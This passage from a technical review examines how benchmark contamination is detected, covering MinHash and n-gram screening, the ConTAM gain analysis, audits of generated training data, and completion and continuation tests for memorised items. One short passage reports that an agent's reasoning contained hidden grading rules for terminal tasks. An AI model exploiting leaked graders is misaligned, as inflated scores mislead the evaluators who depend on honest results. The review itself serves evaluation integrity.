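| 0.4 | 32 bands of 4 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
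| 0.8 | 9 bands of 13 | 2.5% | 3.3% |

These rates look far better than Henzinger's, but they measure a narrower kind of error. Here, a false positive is a pair that MinHash flags even though its true similarity is below the threshold, so computing the exact similarity would remove it. In Henzinger's study, a false positive was a pair of pages with different content, and computing the exact similarity would not have removed most of those.

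Tokpanov and colleagues then recomputed the similarities of 4.8 million flagged pairs and found that false positives were more common among short documents. They suggest this is due to the use of 13-word runs and the larger effect of chance variation on short texts. A 20-word text has only eight runs of 13 words. Two such texts that share eight, seven, six or five runs score 1, 0.78, 0.60 or 0.45, and no scores in between are possible. Every threshold from 0.79 to 1 therefore accepts only identical sets. Benchmark questions are often about this length, so a calibration based on whole documents is likely to underestimate errors on them.

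At a threshold of 0.8, most matched pairs looked almost identical, while at 0.4 the matches included the same scientific paper in two formats. Removing duplicates reduced the corpus from about two trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion at 0.8 and 1.3 trillion at 0.4. Small models trained on the 0.4 version did slightly better overall, though not on every test. This supports a low threshold for removing duplicates, where losing some harmless text matters little, but the comparison didn't measure how many benchmark items either threshold would catch.

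### Do flagged items raise scores?

A match can be real and still make no difference to a model's score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* proposes judging a threshold by this effect, using a procedure called ConTAM, short for Contamination Threshold Analysis Method. The researchers had access to the training data of four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. They scored every item in 13 benchmarks for overlap with that data, then compared each model's result on the whole benchmark with its result on the items below the threshold. The difference is the estimated performance gain:

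$$\text{gain}=\text{score on all items}-\text{score on unflagged items}$$

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, or 70%. A threshold flags 200 questions, of which the model gets 180 right. It gets 520 of the other 800 right, or 65%, so the estimated gain is 5 points. If a lower threshold flags another 200 questions and the model gets 65% of those right too, the score on the remaining 600 is still 65%. The estimated gain stays at 5 points, which suggests that the extra matches were harmless.

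To choose between such thresholds, ConTAM divides the gain by its standard error,

$$z=\frac{\text{gain}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of unflagged items. In the example, z is about 3.1 for the higher threshold and 2.7 for the lower one. The method prefers the higher threshold because it explains the same gain with fewer flagged items.

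The study compared four measures, all based on runs of sub-word tokens. The table shows how many of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark had a statistically significant gain under each measure, with n = 8:

| Measure | Combinations with a significant gain |
|---|---|
| Share of the item's n-grams found in the corpus | 37 |
| Share of its tokens inside a matching n-gram | 36 |
| The same, with matches extended as far as possible | 33 |
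| Share of its tokens in the single longest match | 54 |

Only the longest match showed significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP, probably because the other measures add up short phrases from unrelated documents, like the three cookery phrases that together covered the miso question. The longest match did worse than the others on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most probable ending for a passage. The researchers suggest that scattered fragments of the right ending can raise its probability.

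The best thresholds were about 0.05 for Big Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), 0.08 to 0.12 for MMLU, 0.10 to 0.12 for HumanEval, and 0.35 to 0.40 for Natural Questions (search queries). They varied far more between benchmarks than between models on the same benchmark. They were far below the 0.7 used for PaLM and the 0.8 used for some of the Llama 2 results, but above the threshold of zero, which counts any match, used in most of the other releases the study lists. At the best thresholds, the estimated gain from contamination for the largest Llama model was about 25 points on Big Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval. Developers of earlier models had often reported that contamination made little or no difference, which the study attributes partly to rules that left contaminated items in the "clean" group.

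A longer n had the same effect. On PIQA, 67.9% of items had a match at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the largest Llama model had also gained on many of the items that the longer runs missed. Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the corpus lost useful matches too. Allowing a few mismatched tokens within a match made hardly any difference, because it left the items in almost the same order. The study tested no n below 8, so it does not directly support runs of four.

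These results show that a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 can hide inflated scores, but they are less convincing as a guide to what has been copied. In an 80-token problem, a longest-match score of 0.10 means that eight consecutive tokens match, which is often just a phrase. For example, a GSM8K problem about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles scored 0.115 because the corpus contained a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. The researchers think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, but it could easily come from a different problem with similar wording.

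The gain is also only a correlation, because questions on common subjects share more phrases with any large corpus, and models may find them easier for that reason alone. The study acknowledges that a poorly chosen measure could pick out easy questions instead of contaminated ones. The gain can't be used to judge a benchmark in which nearly all or nearly none of the items are flagged, because one of the groups is then too small. And if a model was too weak to benefit from the copies it saw, real contamination looks like a false match. On COPA and SIQA, two sets of common-sense questions, the measures flagged up to about half the items without any significant gain.

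No one seems to have directly repeated the comparison on newer models. The researchers note that removing the flagged text and retraining the model would be a stronger test, but they considered it too expensive.

### Two checks from 2026

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) retrained models in this way in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, while studying a different subject. They had found that models did better on a benchmark after training on documents with a similar mix of words, and they wanted to rule out copied test items as the explanation. They searched samples of four web corpora for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks. In nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match in any sample. The highest rate was 11.25%, for BoolQ in the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu.

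BoolQ gives the model a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it. The matches were in the passages, many of which also appear in encyclopedias, and did not reveal the answers. The model receives the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it before helps much less than having seen the question with its answer. A contamination rate that counts both kinds of match alike is hard to interpret, so researchers should report which part of each item matched.

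Kim and colleagues then tested whether the matches affected their results. Dropping the flagged test items changed the advantage of their selected training data over a random selection by at most 0.05 percentage points. They also removed every document in another corpus, DCLM, that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark (0.13% of the documents), selected the data again, and trained new models with 1.34 billion parameters. Average accuracy went from 62.39% to 62.17% with the selected data and from 58.26% to 58.77% with the random data. These changes were no larger than those between repeated runs.

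This is good evidence that copied items did not cause the advantage Kim and colleagues were studying, but it is not a strong test of ConTAM's larger estimates. Only 161 of the 36,934 test items had a match in DCLM, so removing those matches could hardly have changed the average score. The retraining also removed only documents with 13-word matches, while ConTAM found many of its gains on items with shorter matches. Kim and colleagues leave open whether overlap contributed to the scores on MMLU and SciQ, a set of science questions.

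The other case involved far more overlap. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tested them on mathematics, common sense and logic. The training data shared 13-word runs with 175 of the 450 logic items (38.9%) and with none of the mathematics or common-sense items. The logic test and part of the training data came from the same collection of problems. The developers had assumed that this collection was reserved for testing, so the script that built the test checked the other sources but not this one.

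These matches are much more serious than their percentage alone would indicate, because they come from a shared source, which explains how whole problems could have entered both sets. A shared encyclopedia passage, by contrast, has an innocent explanation. Removing the flagged items changed individual models' results by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos regard the uneven changes as a sign that some models had memorised more than others.

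That is plausible, but the logic scores were also unstable for other reasons. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in random seed, scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0 on logic, and their averages over all three subjects varied by 7.7 points. Removing test items doesn't retrain the model, so this variation cannot by itself produce a 22-point change within one run. It does make comparisons between models unreliable, because removing the same items could have quite different effects on the scores of two runs of the same recipe. The remaining items may also be harder or easier than those removed. A useful control would be to repeatedly remove 175 unflagged items of similar difficulty and measure how much the scores change.

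## Screening generated training data for benchmark items

Developers usually screen generated text for benchmark items before training a model on it. Where they need to look depends on how an item could have entered the text. The model that generated the text may have memorised the item, a source document may contain it, or someone may have built the prompts from it.

Some public models may reproduce memorised benchmark items. In the continuation tests in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science questions), with their reference answers. MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out 73.8% of HumanEval but only 4.4% of GSM8K, so a model can be fairly safe for generating text in one subject and risky in another. The test prompts gave a very strong cue because they contained solved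 questions from the same benchmark. A developer who asks for a new problem about fractions should get far fewer recitations, but millions of such prompts will still produce some.

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million generated science and mathematics documents. Its developers confirmed 17 contaminated documents, in which the generating model had repeated GSM8K or MMLU questions word for word.

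Some web pages quote exam questions, so source documents are a risk whenever the writing model rephrases or summarises existing text. A search of the generated text will find questions whose wording the model keeps, but only a search of the source documents will find those it rewords.

Developers can also introduce benchmark items by using them as examples or starting material. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, tried to avoid this while drawing on real programming contests. They had GPT-4o extract features from 10,000 code snippets in TACO, a collection of contest problems, and had another model combine those features into new tasks. They used the results to train the X-Coder family of models. None of the training tasks is a TACO problem, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features come from real data and that the models that generated the data may also have learned from real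 problems.

### A screening run from start to finish

A full screen covers the text that goes into the generator as well as the text that comes out:

1. Collect the test files of every benchmark that will be used to evaluate the new model. Keep each item's question, options, passage and reference answer in separate fields, and record the number of items.
2. Normalise the items, build their shingle table and set aside stock wording. List the items that are too short for the chosen n and give them an exact-match rule.
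3. Scan the source documents and prompts, and drop any that contain benchmark items before generating anything.
4. Generate the data, then insert exact and edited copies of some benchmark items into a duplicate of it.
5. Scan everything in that duplicate that the new model would train on, including reasoning and answers. Score the candidates by containment or in windows, and apply the calibrated threshold.
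6. Read the flagged matches, or a sample from each benchmark if there are too many.
7. Delete the records that contain real copies, and check the other records made from the same source passage or prompt.
8. Scan the final training files again and publish the counts.

When a shingle search finds a copied test question in one record, related records need checking too, because the writing model may have reworded the question there and the search would miss a paraphrase. The pipeline in *Beyond Rephrasing*, for example, can produce up to 48 textbooks on one subject from the same pool of sources, so a question copied word for word in one book could easily be paraphrased in several others.

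Checking the matches by hand can greatly change the result. The *QVAC Genesis III* scan also flagged 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the developers read them and found that all were false. With the 17 confirmed documents included, at most about one in twelve flagged matches was a real copy. The developers compare their 17 contaminated documents with 313 in Cosmopedia-v2, an older synthetic corpus of only 39.1 million documents. That comparison is fair only if someone checked the Cosmopedia matches just as carefully.

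The final scan should cover the files the training program will read. Developers often merge, reformat or add data after the first scan, and a script can skip a source, as happened with the Greek logic problems that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested.

Published overlap rates should use the number of distinct benchmark questions as the denominator. *QVAC Genesis III* reports its overlap with the MMLU test set as 3 out of 56,168, or 0.005%. But the MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, exactly a quarter of that number, so the program may have counted each question once for each of its four options. Three distinct questions would be 0.02% of the test set. Both rates are tiny, but a fourfold difference would matter in a more contaminated corpus.

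### Five checks from 2026

These screens varied considerably across five studies from 2026. *CHIMERA* is a set of 9,225 reasoning problems that GPT-5 wrote from a list of topics. Its developers compared them with GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Wu and colleagues compared their generated programming tasks with two versions of LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from recent contests.

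*BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 210,000 training samples in the humanities and social sciences, each with an instruction, a better response and a worse one. *Beyond Rephrasing* screened 686,000 generated textbooks. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) presents a system that turns chess videos into a written reference book, which a language model consults while answering questions. The system doesn't change the model's weights, but test questions in the reference book would inflate its score much as test questions in training data would.

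| Study | Texts compared | Length of runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CHIMERA* | 9,225 generated questions with the questions in GPQA-Diamond and HLE | 8 and 13 | Each generated question's highest Jaccard similarity, averaged | GPQA-Diamond: 0 and 0. HLE: 7.89 × 10⁻⁶ and 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 202,128 generated tasks with 268 problems in LiveCodeBench v5 and 175 in v6 | 5 and 13 tokens | Highest containment of a test problem in any one task | v5: 0.113 and 0.069. v6: 0.101 and 0.051 |
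| Peng and colleagues | Generated instructions with the queries in nine benchmarks | 13 for exact matches, not given for MinHash | Any exact match, or a Jaccard similarity of 0.7 estimated with 128 hashes | 0.00% on both |
| *Beyond Rephrasing* | 686,000 generated books with benchmark test items | 13 English words or 26 Chinese characters | Any shared run | 579 books removed |
| Zhao and colleagues | 110 test questions with 174 generated questions and 2,564 pieces of video subtitles | Not given for Jaccard | Each test question's highest Jaccard similarity | None at 0.8 or more. Means of 0.389 and 0.184 |

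### What a zero can hide

The *CHIMERA* score finds each generated question's closest match among the test questions and averages the results:

$$\text{Score}_n=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}J_n(t,s)$$

Here T is the set of generated questions, S is the set of test questions and J_n is the Jaccard similarity for runs of length n.

No score can be negative, so an average of exactly zero means that all 9,225 scores are zero. The two zeros for GPQA-Diamond mean that no generated question shares an 8-gram with it, and the 13-gram zero for HLE means that none shares a 13-gram with that benchmark. So no GPQA-Diamond question of at least eight tokens and no HLE question of at least 13 can appear verbatim in the generated questions.

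The 8-gram result for HLE leaves a little room. Multiplying the mean by 9,225 gives a total of only 0.073. If one generated question had been identical to an HLE question, it would have added 1 to the total and raised the mean to at least 1.08 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 14 times the reported figure. The generated questions average 211 words. If the n-grams are runs of words, a question of that length has 204 of them, and the total could conceal any one of these:

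- about 30 questions that each share a single eight-word run with an HLE question of the same length
- four questions that each contain a different ten-word HLE question word for word
- one copy of a 211-word HLE question with every ninth word replaced

The absence of 13-gram matches doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because none of them involves 13 matching words in a row. Stock phrases are the most likely explanation, but the highest score and the matching text would have confirmed or ruled this out. The only exact copies the mean score could hide are very short items inside much longer questions.

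Rounding can also hide matches. Peng and colleagues describe the 13-gram overlap as zero and report it as 0.00% for each benchmark. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, has 4,468,262 distinct 13-grams. If the percentage is the share of a benchmark's distinct 13-grams that matched, NarrativeQA could have up to 223 matches and still round to 0.00%. In IFEval, an instruction-following test with 13,299 distinct 13-grams, a single match would have appeared as 0.01%. There may well have been no matches in any benchmark, but a raw count would have removed the doubt.

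### Edits that long runs miss

All the checks except the one on chess videos used runs of 13 words, so they would miss a 25-word question if only its middle word were replaced.

Peng and colleagues added MinHash, which could catch copies like this. But the edited 25-word question has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.69 with four-word shingles, just below their threshold of 0.7, and of 0 with 13-word shingles. It would exceed the threshold only with shingles of three words or fewer. Even then, scores close to 0.7 would be uncertain, because an estimate from 128 hashes has a standard error of about 0.04. Peng and colleagues conclude that their data contain no test items or paraphrases of them. Their check supports the claim about test items for the instructions in the nine benchmarks, but it can't rule out paraphrases.

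Wu and colleagues have a stronger case because they also used 5-grams. If a LiveCodeBench problem has 300 tokens, a copy would need at least 21 of them replaced, or about one in 14, to lower its 13-gram containment to 0.069. Lowering its 5-gram containment to 0.113 would take at least 53 replacements, or more than one token in six. The 5-gram result therefore rules out lightly edited copies as well as exact ones. A thorough rewrite could still score this low.

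They also ran the same comparison on OpenCodeReasoning, a training set that contains real contest problems. Its highest 5-gram containment was 0.229 for LiveCodeBench v5 and 0.272 for v6, at least twice the figures for the generated tasks. OpenCodeReasoning has only 28,497 prompts, a seventh as many as the generated set, so it had fewer chances of an accidental match. Its higher scores suggest the measure responds to real contest wording.

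Even so, the generated tasks contain some 13-token matches. A containment of 0.069 in a 300-token problem means about 20 shared runs, which a single shared passage of 32 tokens would produce. A standard description of the input format could be that long. The rule in *Beyond Rephrasing*, which removes any text that shares even one run with a test item, would have deleted the task.

No published screen of generated training data appears to use four-word shingles; the closest checks use runs of five. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares 1,535 generated tasks with 12 groups of benchmarks and reports a highest 5-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.006024, the score of two texts that share one run out of 166. A separate search for shared mathematical text found 405 pairs with short overlaps. The developers combined these with other close matches, removed duplicates, and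 had the resulting 190 pairs reviewed for similarity of meaning; the review classed none as contaminated. This makes the result more convincing, because the review could catch a reworded task that shares few runs with the original.

*Agent-R²* reports 5-gram similarities between the files attached to its generated office tasks and the documents in two benchmarks. The highest was 0.125 for GDPval, which tests professional work, and 0.023 for OfficeQA, which tests question answering about official documents. For comparison, two different issues of the US Treasury Bulletin had a similarity of 0.36. These low scores make it unlikely that any attachment is a near-copy of a benchmark document of similar length. They are much weaker evidence against a short copied passage inside a long file.

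Questions in a standard format can have much higher background overlap. In *League of LLMs* (2025), language models write questions to test one another. The 5-gram overlap averaged 5.11% between the mathematics questions and MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K, and 5.90% between the programming questions and two coding benchmarks. These averages could come from stock wording, a few copies or both. A screen using four-word shingles would usually have a higher background.

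### Text that the screens left out

A low score applies only to the text that the developers compared. The *CHIMERA* check included the generated questions but not the accompanying reasoning. The questions average 211 words and the solutions 11,121, so the check covered about 2% of the words in the dataset. Wu and colleagues likewise compared only the tasks, about 134 million tokens, and not the 3.25 billion tokens of solutions. The omission is less serious in their case, because LiveCodeBench runs each program against tests and does not look for one particular answer.

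*CHIMERA* also checked only two of the seven benchmarks used to evaluate its model. The other five were mathematics competitions, although mathematics makes up 48.3% of the dataset. For one of these, the dates are better evidence against copying than a shingle search would be. The model's largest gain, 9.7 percentage points, was on the November 2025 round of HMMT, a contest for school students. The versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 that wrote the questions and solutions date from August and July 2025, so neither could have memorised that round's problems.

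Peng and colleagues compared the instructions with the benchmark queries but left out the responses, which carry the greater risk. They took web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, had a model clean up the text, and then had it write an instruction to which each document would be a suitable response. The documents became the training responses. In the one full example they print, the instruction accounts for only 252 of 1,735 tokens. A document could contain a benchmark passage, or even a question with its answer, and the check would not detect it. The check also covered only nine of the study's 17 benchmarks.

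Zhao and colleagues compared the test questions with the source text, but Jaccard similarity was a poor choice because each piece of subtitles has about 220 tokens, far more than a question. If a piece with 120 distinct words contained all 50 distinct words of a question, their single-word similarity would be 50/120, or 0.42, well below the threshold of 0.8. The study also measured the overlap in word pairs, which averaged 0.208 and never reached 0.8. If that measure is containment, it is more useful for the subtitles than the Jaccard result.

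The comparison with the 174 generated questions is fairer because the texts are of similar length. The mean Jaccard similarity of 0.389 is higher than the mean word-pair overlap of 0.295, which suggests that the Jaccard score uses single words. If so, a threshold of 0.8 is strict. A copy of a question with 20 distinct words scores 0.82 if two of them are replaced and 0.74 if three are. A tenth of the test questions scored above 0.468, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how far above. The result rules out nearly exact copies but not moderately edited ones. They also did not compare the test questions with the finished reference book, which the model reads during the test. The book draws on the subtitles and the generated questions, but the model that wrote it could have added material from memory.

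*Beyond Rephrasing* describes the most complete check of the five, since its developers scanned the full text of both the generated books and the source documents. The table gives the number of documents that shared at least one 13-gram with each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Source documents | Generated books |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 5,320 | 179 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,867 | 147 |
| UGPhysics | 2,538 | 184 |
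| MMLU-Redux | 1,770 | 36 |
| MATH | 208 | 31 |
| U-MATH | 80 | 0 |
| BBH | 41 | 2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12,825 | 579 |

The sources have about eight times as many flagged documents per billion tokens as the books, so the rewriting did make a difference. Flagged documents still make up about 0.07% of the tokens in both collections because a flagged book is about eight times as long as a flagged source document. Some questions probably disappeared because the writing model never used those sources, and others may have survived in different words. The study treats the source scan as an audit and reports removing only the flagged books. Tracing each flagged source to the books that used it would have shown where to look for paraphrases.

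The source total also covers only the benchmarks in the study's results. Across all the benchmarks they scanned for, the developers flagged 0.95 billion tokens of source text, about 1.1% of the pool. Someone reusing the books to train a model for different benchmarks would need the larger figure.

Removing a whole book for one shared run is a cautious policy. The 579 books contained 22.9 million tokens, an average of nearly 40,000 each, and a text that long has many chances to match by accident. All four of phi-1's matches were accidental, even though they were much shorter. The counts, which the developers call upper bounds on true leakage, are upper bounds only for verbatim copies of items with at least 13 words. The developers acknowledge that the scan does not rule out paraphrases.

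Paraphrased items are unlikely to explain the study's main finding, though. The developers trained one model on complete books and another on the same text split into separate sections, so any leaked item that remained was in both versions. The first model scored 1.02 points higher on average. Leaked items could have contributed to the 1.09-point gain over natural books, because the two models in that comparison trained on different text.

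Checking a random sample is a reasonable way to estimate how common copies are, but it can't show that a dataset has none. *GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026) presents 303,000 generated Korean questions, but its developers compared only 20,000 of them, chosen at random, with the benchmarks. They used runs of three characters, and the highest Jaccard similarity was 0.163. If the full set had contained ten exact copies of test questions, the sample would have missed all of them about half the time. At the 95% confidence level, the full set could contain as many as 44 copies even though the sample had none.

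### Showing that a screen can find a copy

A screen may find nothing because the generated text contains no copies or because the program has a fault, such as normalising the benchmark differently from the generated text. None of the five studies reports adding a known copy to the generated text to check that the screen would find it.

Some of their results indirectly suggest that the searches work. The scan in *Beyond Rephrasing* flagged thousands of documents, so it can find shared runs. The *CHIMERA* program found at least one match, because its 8-gram score for HLE is small but not zero, and Wu and colleagues had their comparison with real contest problems. Peng and colleagues report two results for each of nine benchmarks, and all 18 are 0.00%. A broken search would produce the same table even if the data were contaminated.

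The developers of *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes training data for reasoning models, did test their screen on planted copies. They took questions from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, left some unchanged and altered others in three ways. They also wrote original questions to check for false alarms. Their screen flags a training question if it shares an n-gram with a test question or if the two have an Indel similarity of at least 75%. Indel similarity counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. In terms of the longest common subsequence, it is

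$$\frac{2\times\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{combined length of the two texts}}$$

The final version caught 99.6% of the planted items, missing 12 of 3,092. The developers had tuned the screen on this kind of test data, so it would probably miss more copies with edits they had not tried. The Indel score also falls when the text is longer than the question copied into it. A 30-character question copied into a 60-character text scores only 0.67, so only the n-gram rule can catch it.

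A developer can avoid the tuning problem by holding back some planted copies until the settings are final. If the screen then finds all 100 held-back copies, its miss rate for that kind of edit is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The planted copies should appear in the solutions as well as the questions.

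## Testing what a model writes for benchmark items

An investigator who cannot see a model's training data can still test the model's output in two ways. In a completion test, the investigator gives the model the start of a benchmark item and compares what it writes next with the rest of the item. In a continuation test, the investigator gives the model a prompt made of complete items, lets it keep writing, and searches the output for other items from the same benchmark.

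Completion tests check every item directly, but each prompt includes part of the item. In a continuation test, the prompt includes no part of the items being checked, so a match is stronger evidence. However, a continuation test finds only the items that the model happens to write.

### Keeping the prompt out of the comparison

Both tests must exclude any text that the model could have copied from its prompt. Suppose a model is given the first half of a 30-word question and writes 15 words that share nothing with the real ending. If the program joins the prompt to the output and compares the result with the full question, they share 12 of 42 distinct four-word shingles, a similarity of 0.29. If the prompt contains 80% of the question, the score rises to 0.64, higher than the 0.54 for a real copy with two words replaced, even though the model has recalled nothing in either case. The program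 should compare only the generated words with the missing words, leaving out shingles that include words from both the prompt and the output.

Continuation tests have the same flaw because base models often repeat their prompts. In one HumanEval prompt printed in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a solved example is also a HumanEval test problem, so a model that copied it would seem to have leaked it. The study ignores the current question and all the solved examples when it searches an output. A test problem in one prompt can still count as leaked if the model writes it in response to a different prompt.

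For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the excluded text must also include all tool outputs. The same paper tests the model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer terminal tasks with grading tests hidden from the model. An automatic judge searched the model's reasoning for hidden grading rules, ignoring any that the instructions or earlier tool outputs had supplied. It found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for the previous version, Kimi K3. The judge compared meanings, so these are not verbatim matches, and a model might guess some rules from ordinary practice.

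### Predicting the next few tokens

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, proposed an early completion test called n-gram accuracy. They join an item's question and answer, pick five random starting points, and have the model predict the next n tokens at each point from everything before it. A prediction counts only if all n tokens are right:

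$$\text{n-gram accuracy}=\frac{\text{runs predicted exactly}}{5\times\text{number of items}}$$

This differs from comparing shingle sets, because each run has to appear at one particular place.

Some text is easy to predict without having seen it, so Xu and colleagues needed a baseline. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each benchmark three times and measured how accurately models predicted both the original and the paraphrases. In their worked example, a model predicts 38.47% of the runs in the original and 21.52% in the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44.06%. Paraphrases written by a model may be easier or harder to predict than human text, so Xu and colleagues also compared the drop on a benchmark's training portion with the drop on its test portion. This cancels much of the bias but hides contamination that affects both portions equally.

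They tested 31 models on GSM8K and MATH, using up to 3,000 items from each training and test set. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, predicted all five 5-grams correctly for 223 items in the GSM8K training set, 67 in the MATH training set and 25 in the MATH test set. If a model predicted each 5-gram independently with 38.47% accuracy, as in the worked example, it would get all five right for about 0.8% of items, or 25 in 3,000. At the paraphrases' accuracy of 21.52%, it would do so for only one or two. The count of 25 is therefore hard to interpret without the same count for paraphrased items, but 223 is much harder to attribute to luck.

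Exact matching also fails if the training data had a different format from the benchmark. Aquila2-34B, whose developers had accidentally exposed it to the whole GSM8K test set, kept predicting "The answer is" where the benchmark has the marker "####". A shingle comparison of a longer completion would be less affected, since only the few shingles containing the marker would change.

### A test with known leaks

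In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) measured how often a completion test is right. For each model, they chose 600 questions that it answered incorrectly and that were relatively hard for it to predict. They trained the model on 300 of these, then tested it on all 600. The experiment covered four models and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag.

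The paper's best test gives the model a question and any earlier options, and the model writes the next option. An option counts as reproduced if its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest common subsequence, is at least 0.75. The test flags the question if the model reproduces at least one of its four options. The paper calls this an n-gram method, although it does not compare n-grams.

On HellaSwag, where the options are long endings to a passage, the test found 92% to 100% of the leaked questions and raised no false alarms. On MMLU it found at least 98%, but only 70% to 80% of the flagged questions were real leaks. Those percentages imply the false-alarm rates below, shown next to the share of the full MMLU benchmark that the test flagged in the publicly released models:

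| Model | False alarms among 300 unleaked questions | Share of full MMLU flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25% | 30.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 39.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 37.94% |

The two columns are so close that false alarms could account for nearly all the questions flagged in the full benchmark. But the extra training may have raised the false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues found that training on some benchmark items also made a model better at predicting others from the same benchmark. The released models didn't get this extra training in the experiment, so their false-alarm rate could be lower, but nobody measured it.

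Many MMLU options follow a fixed pattern, such as "True, False" or "Wrong, Not wrong", so a model can guess an option from earlier ones in the prompt. Hidayat and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Requiring more than one option to match would help, as would ignoring options that occur in many questions.

They also produced a "cleaned" MMLU by removing 6,547 of its 14,042 questions, each of which at least one model had both reproduced and answered correctly. Scores fell for all seven models, but removing questions that models answer correctly tends to lower their scores even if none had leaked. Qwen2.5-7B answered 64.12% of its flagged questions correctly, less than its 69.8% on the whole benchmark.

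### What a guessed ending scores without leakage

Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) used Jaccard similarity in a completion test in *BT-APE*, a paper mainly about writing prompts that classify software requirements (short statements of what a program must do). To check whether five models had already memorized the test data, they removed the second half of each requirement and asked the models to write an ending of about the same length.

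The mean similarity between the guessed and real endings ranged from 0.1048 for Qwen2-7B to 0.1648 for Ministral-8B, and the maximum on any one dataset was 0.1695. The scores appear to compare single words, although the paper does not specify n. Two endings of ten distinct words each have a similarity of 0.11 if they share two words and 0.18 if they share three. The means are therefore about what one would expect from endings that share words like "the", "to" and "user".

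Nobody knows what these models would score on requirements that were not in their training data. A baseline of 0.15 would make the results unremarkable, and one of 0.03 would make them suspicious. Zadenoori and colleagues note that the scores are well below 0.5 but do not draw a firm conclusion about leakage. They are right to be cautious, because 0.5 is not a measured baseline.

The best baseline would be the same test on similar requirements written after the models' training data were collected, like the new competition problems that Anand used. Paraphrases are a reasonable substitute. An easier check is to compare each guessed ending with the real ending of a different requirement. This measures how much overlap comes from the field's vocabulary, but the baseline is too low because the first half of a requirement also helps a model guess the second.

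As with the *CHIMERA* averages, the mean does not rule out a few exact copies. If Ministral-8B had reproduced 5% of the endings word for word and averaged 0.12 on the rest, its mean would be 0.164, almost exactly the reported value. Its 90th percentile was about 0.32, so at most a tenth of its endings could be exact copies.

Four-word shingles would make copies easier to see here. A ten-word ending has seven of them, and an ordinary guess would usually share none. If the guess also had ten words, one shared shingle would give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.08, while an exact copy would give 1. The clean baseline would be close to zero, although the model could still match stock phrases such as "the system shall allow".

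### Letting the model write on

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a continuation test to compare base models from DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3), Xiaomi (MiMo) and Baidu (ERNIE) on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained three to eight solved examples before the test question. The researchers disabled the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept writing until it reached a fixed limit, which ranged from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

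They did not use Jaccard similarity or any other partial score, but counted exact matches at three levels:

1. the complete question
2. the question and any options, passage or public examples that belong to it
3. all of that and the reference answer

Every part of a benchmark item has to match text in the same generated item, so a question does not count as a match because its answer appears in a later one. Answer options may appear in any order. A program that solves a HumanEval problem differently from the reference answer does not count as a match for that answer.

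This table gives the percentage of each benchmark that the models wrote out, first for the question alone and then for the complete item:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 22.0 / 9.1 | 18.9 / 6.7 | 78.0 / 73.8 | 98.2 / 96.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 23.2 / 2.4 | 17.7 / 2.4 | 72.0 / 7.9 | 98.8 / 6.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 89.0 / 85.4 |
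| GSM8K | 0.8 / 0.8 | 5.4 / 5.1 | 4.7 / 4.4 | 82.0 / 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 44.6 / 34.6 |
| PIQA | 2.7 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| DROP | 12.5 / 3.3 | 8.8 / 2.1 | 10.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 14.8 / 12.7 | 15.7 / 12.6 | 16.5 / 13.8 | 17.1 / 14.4 |

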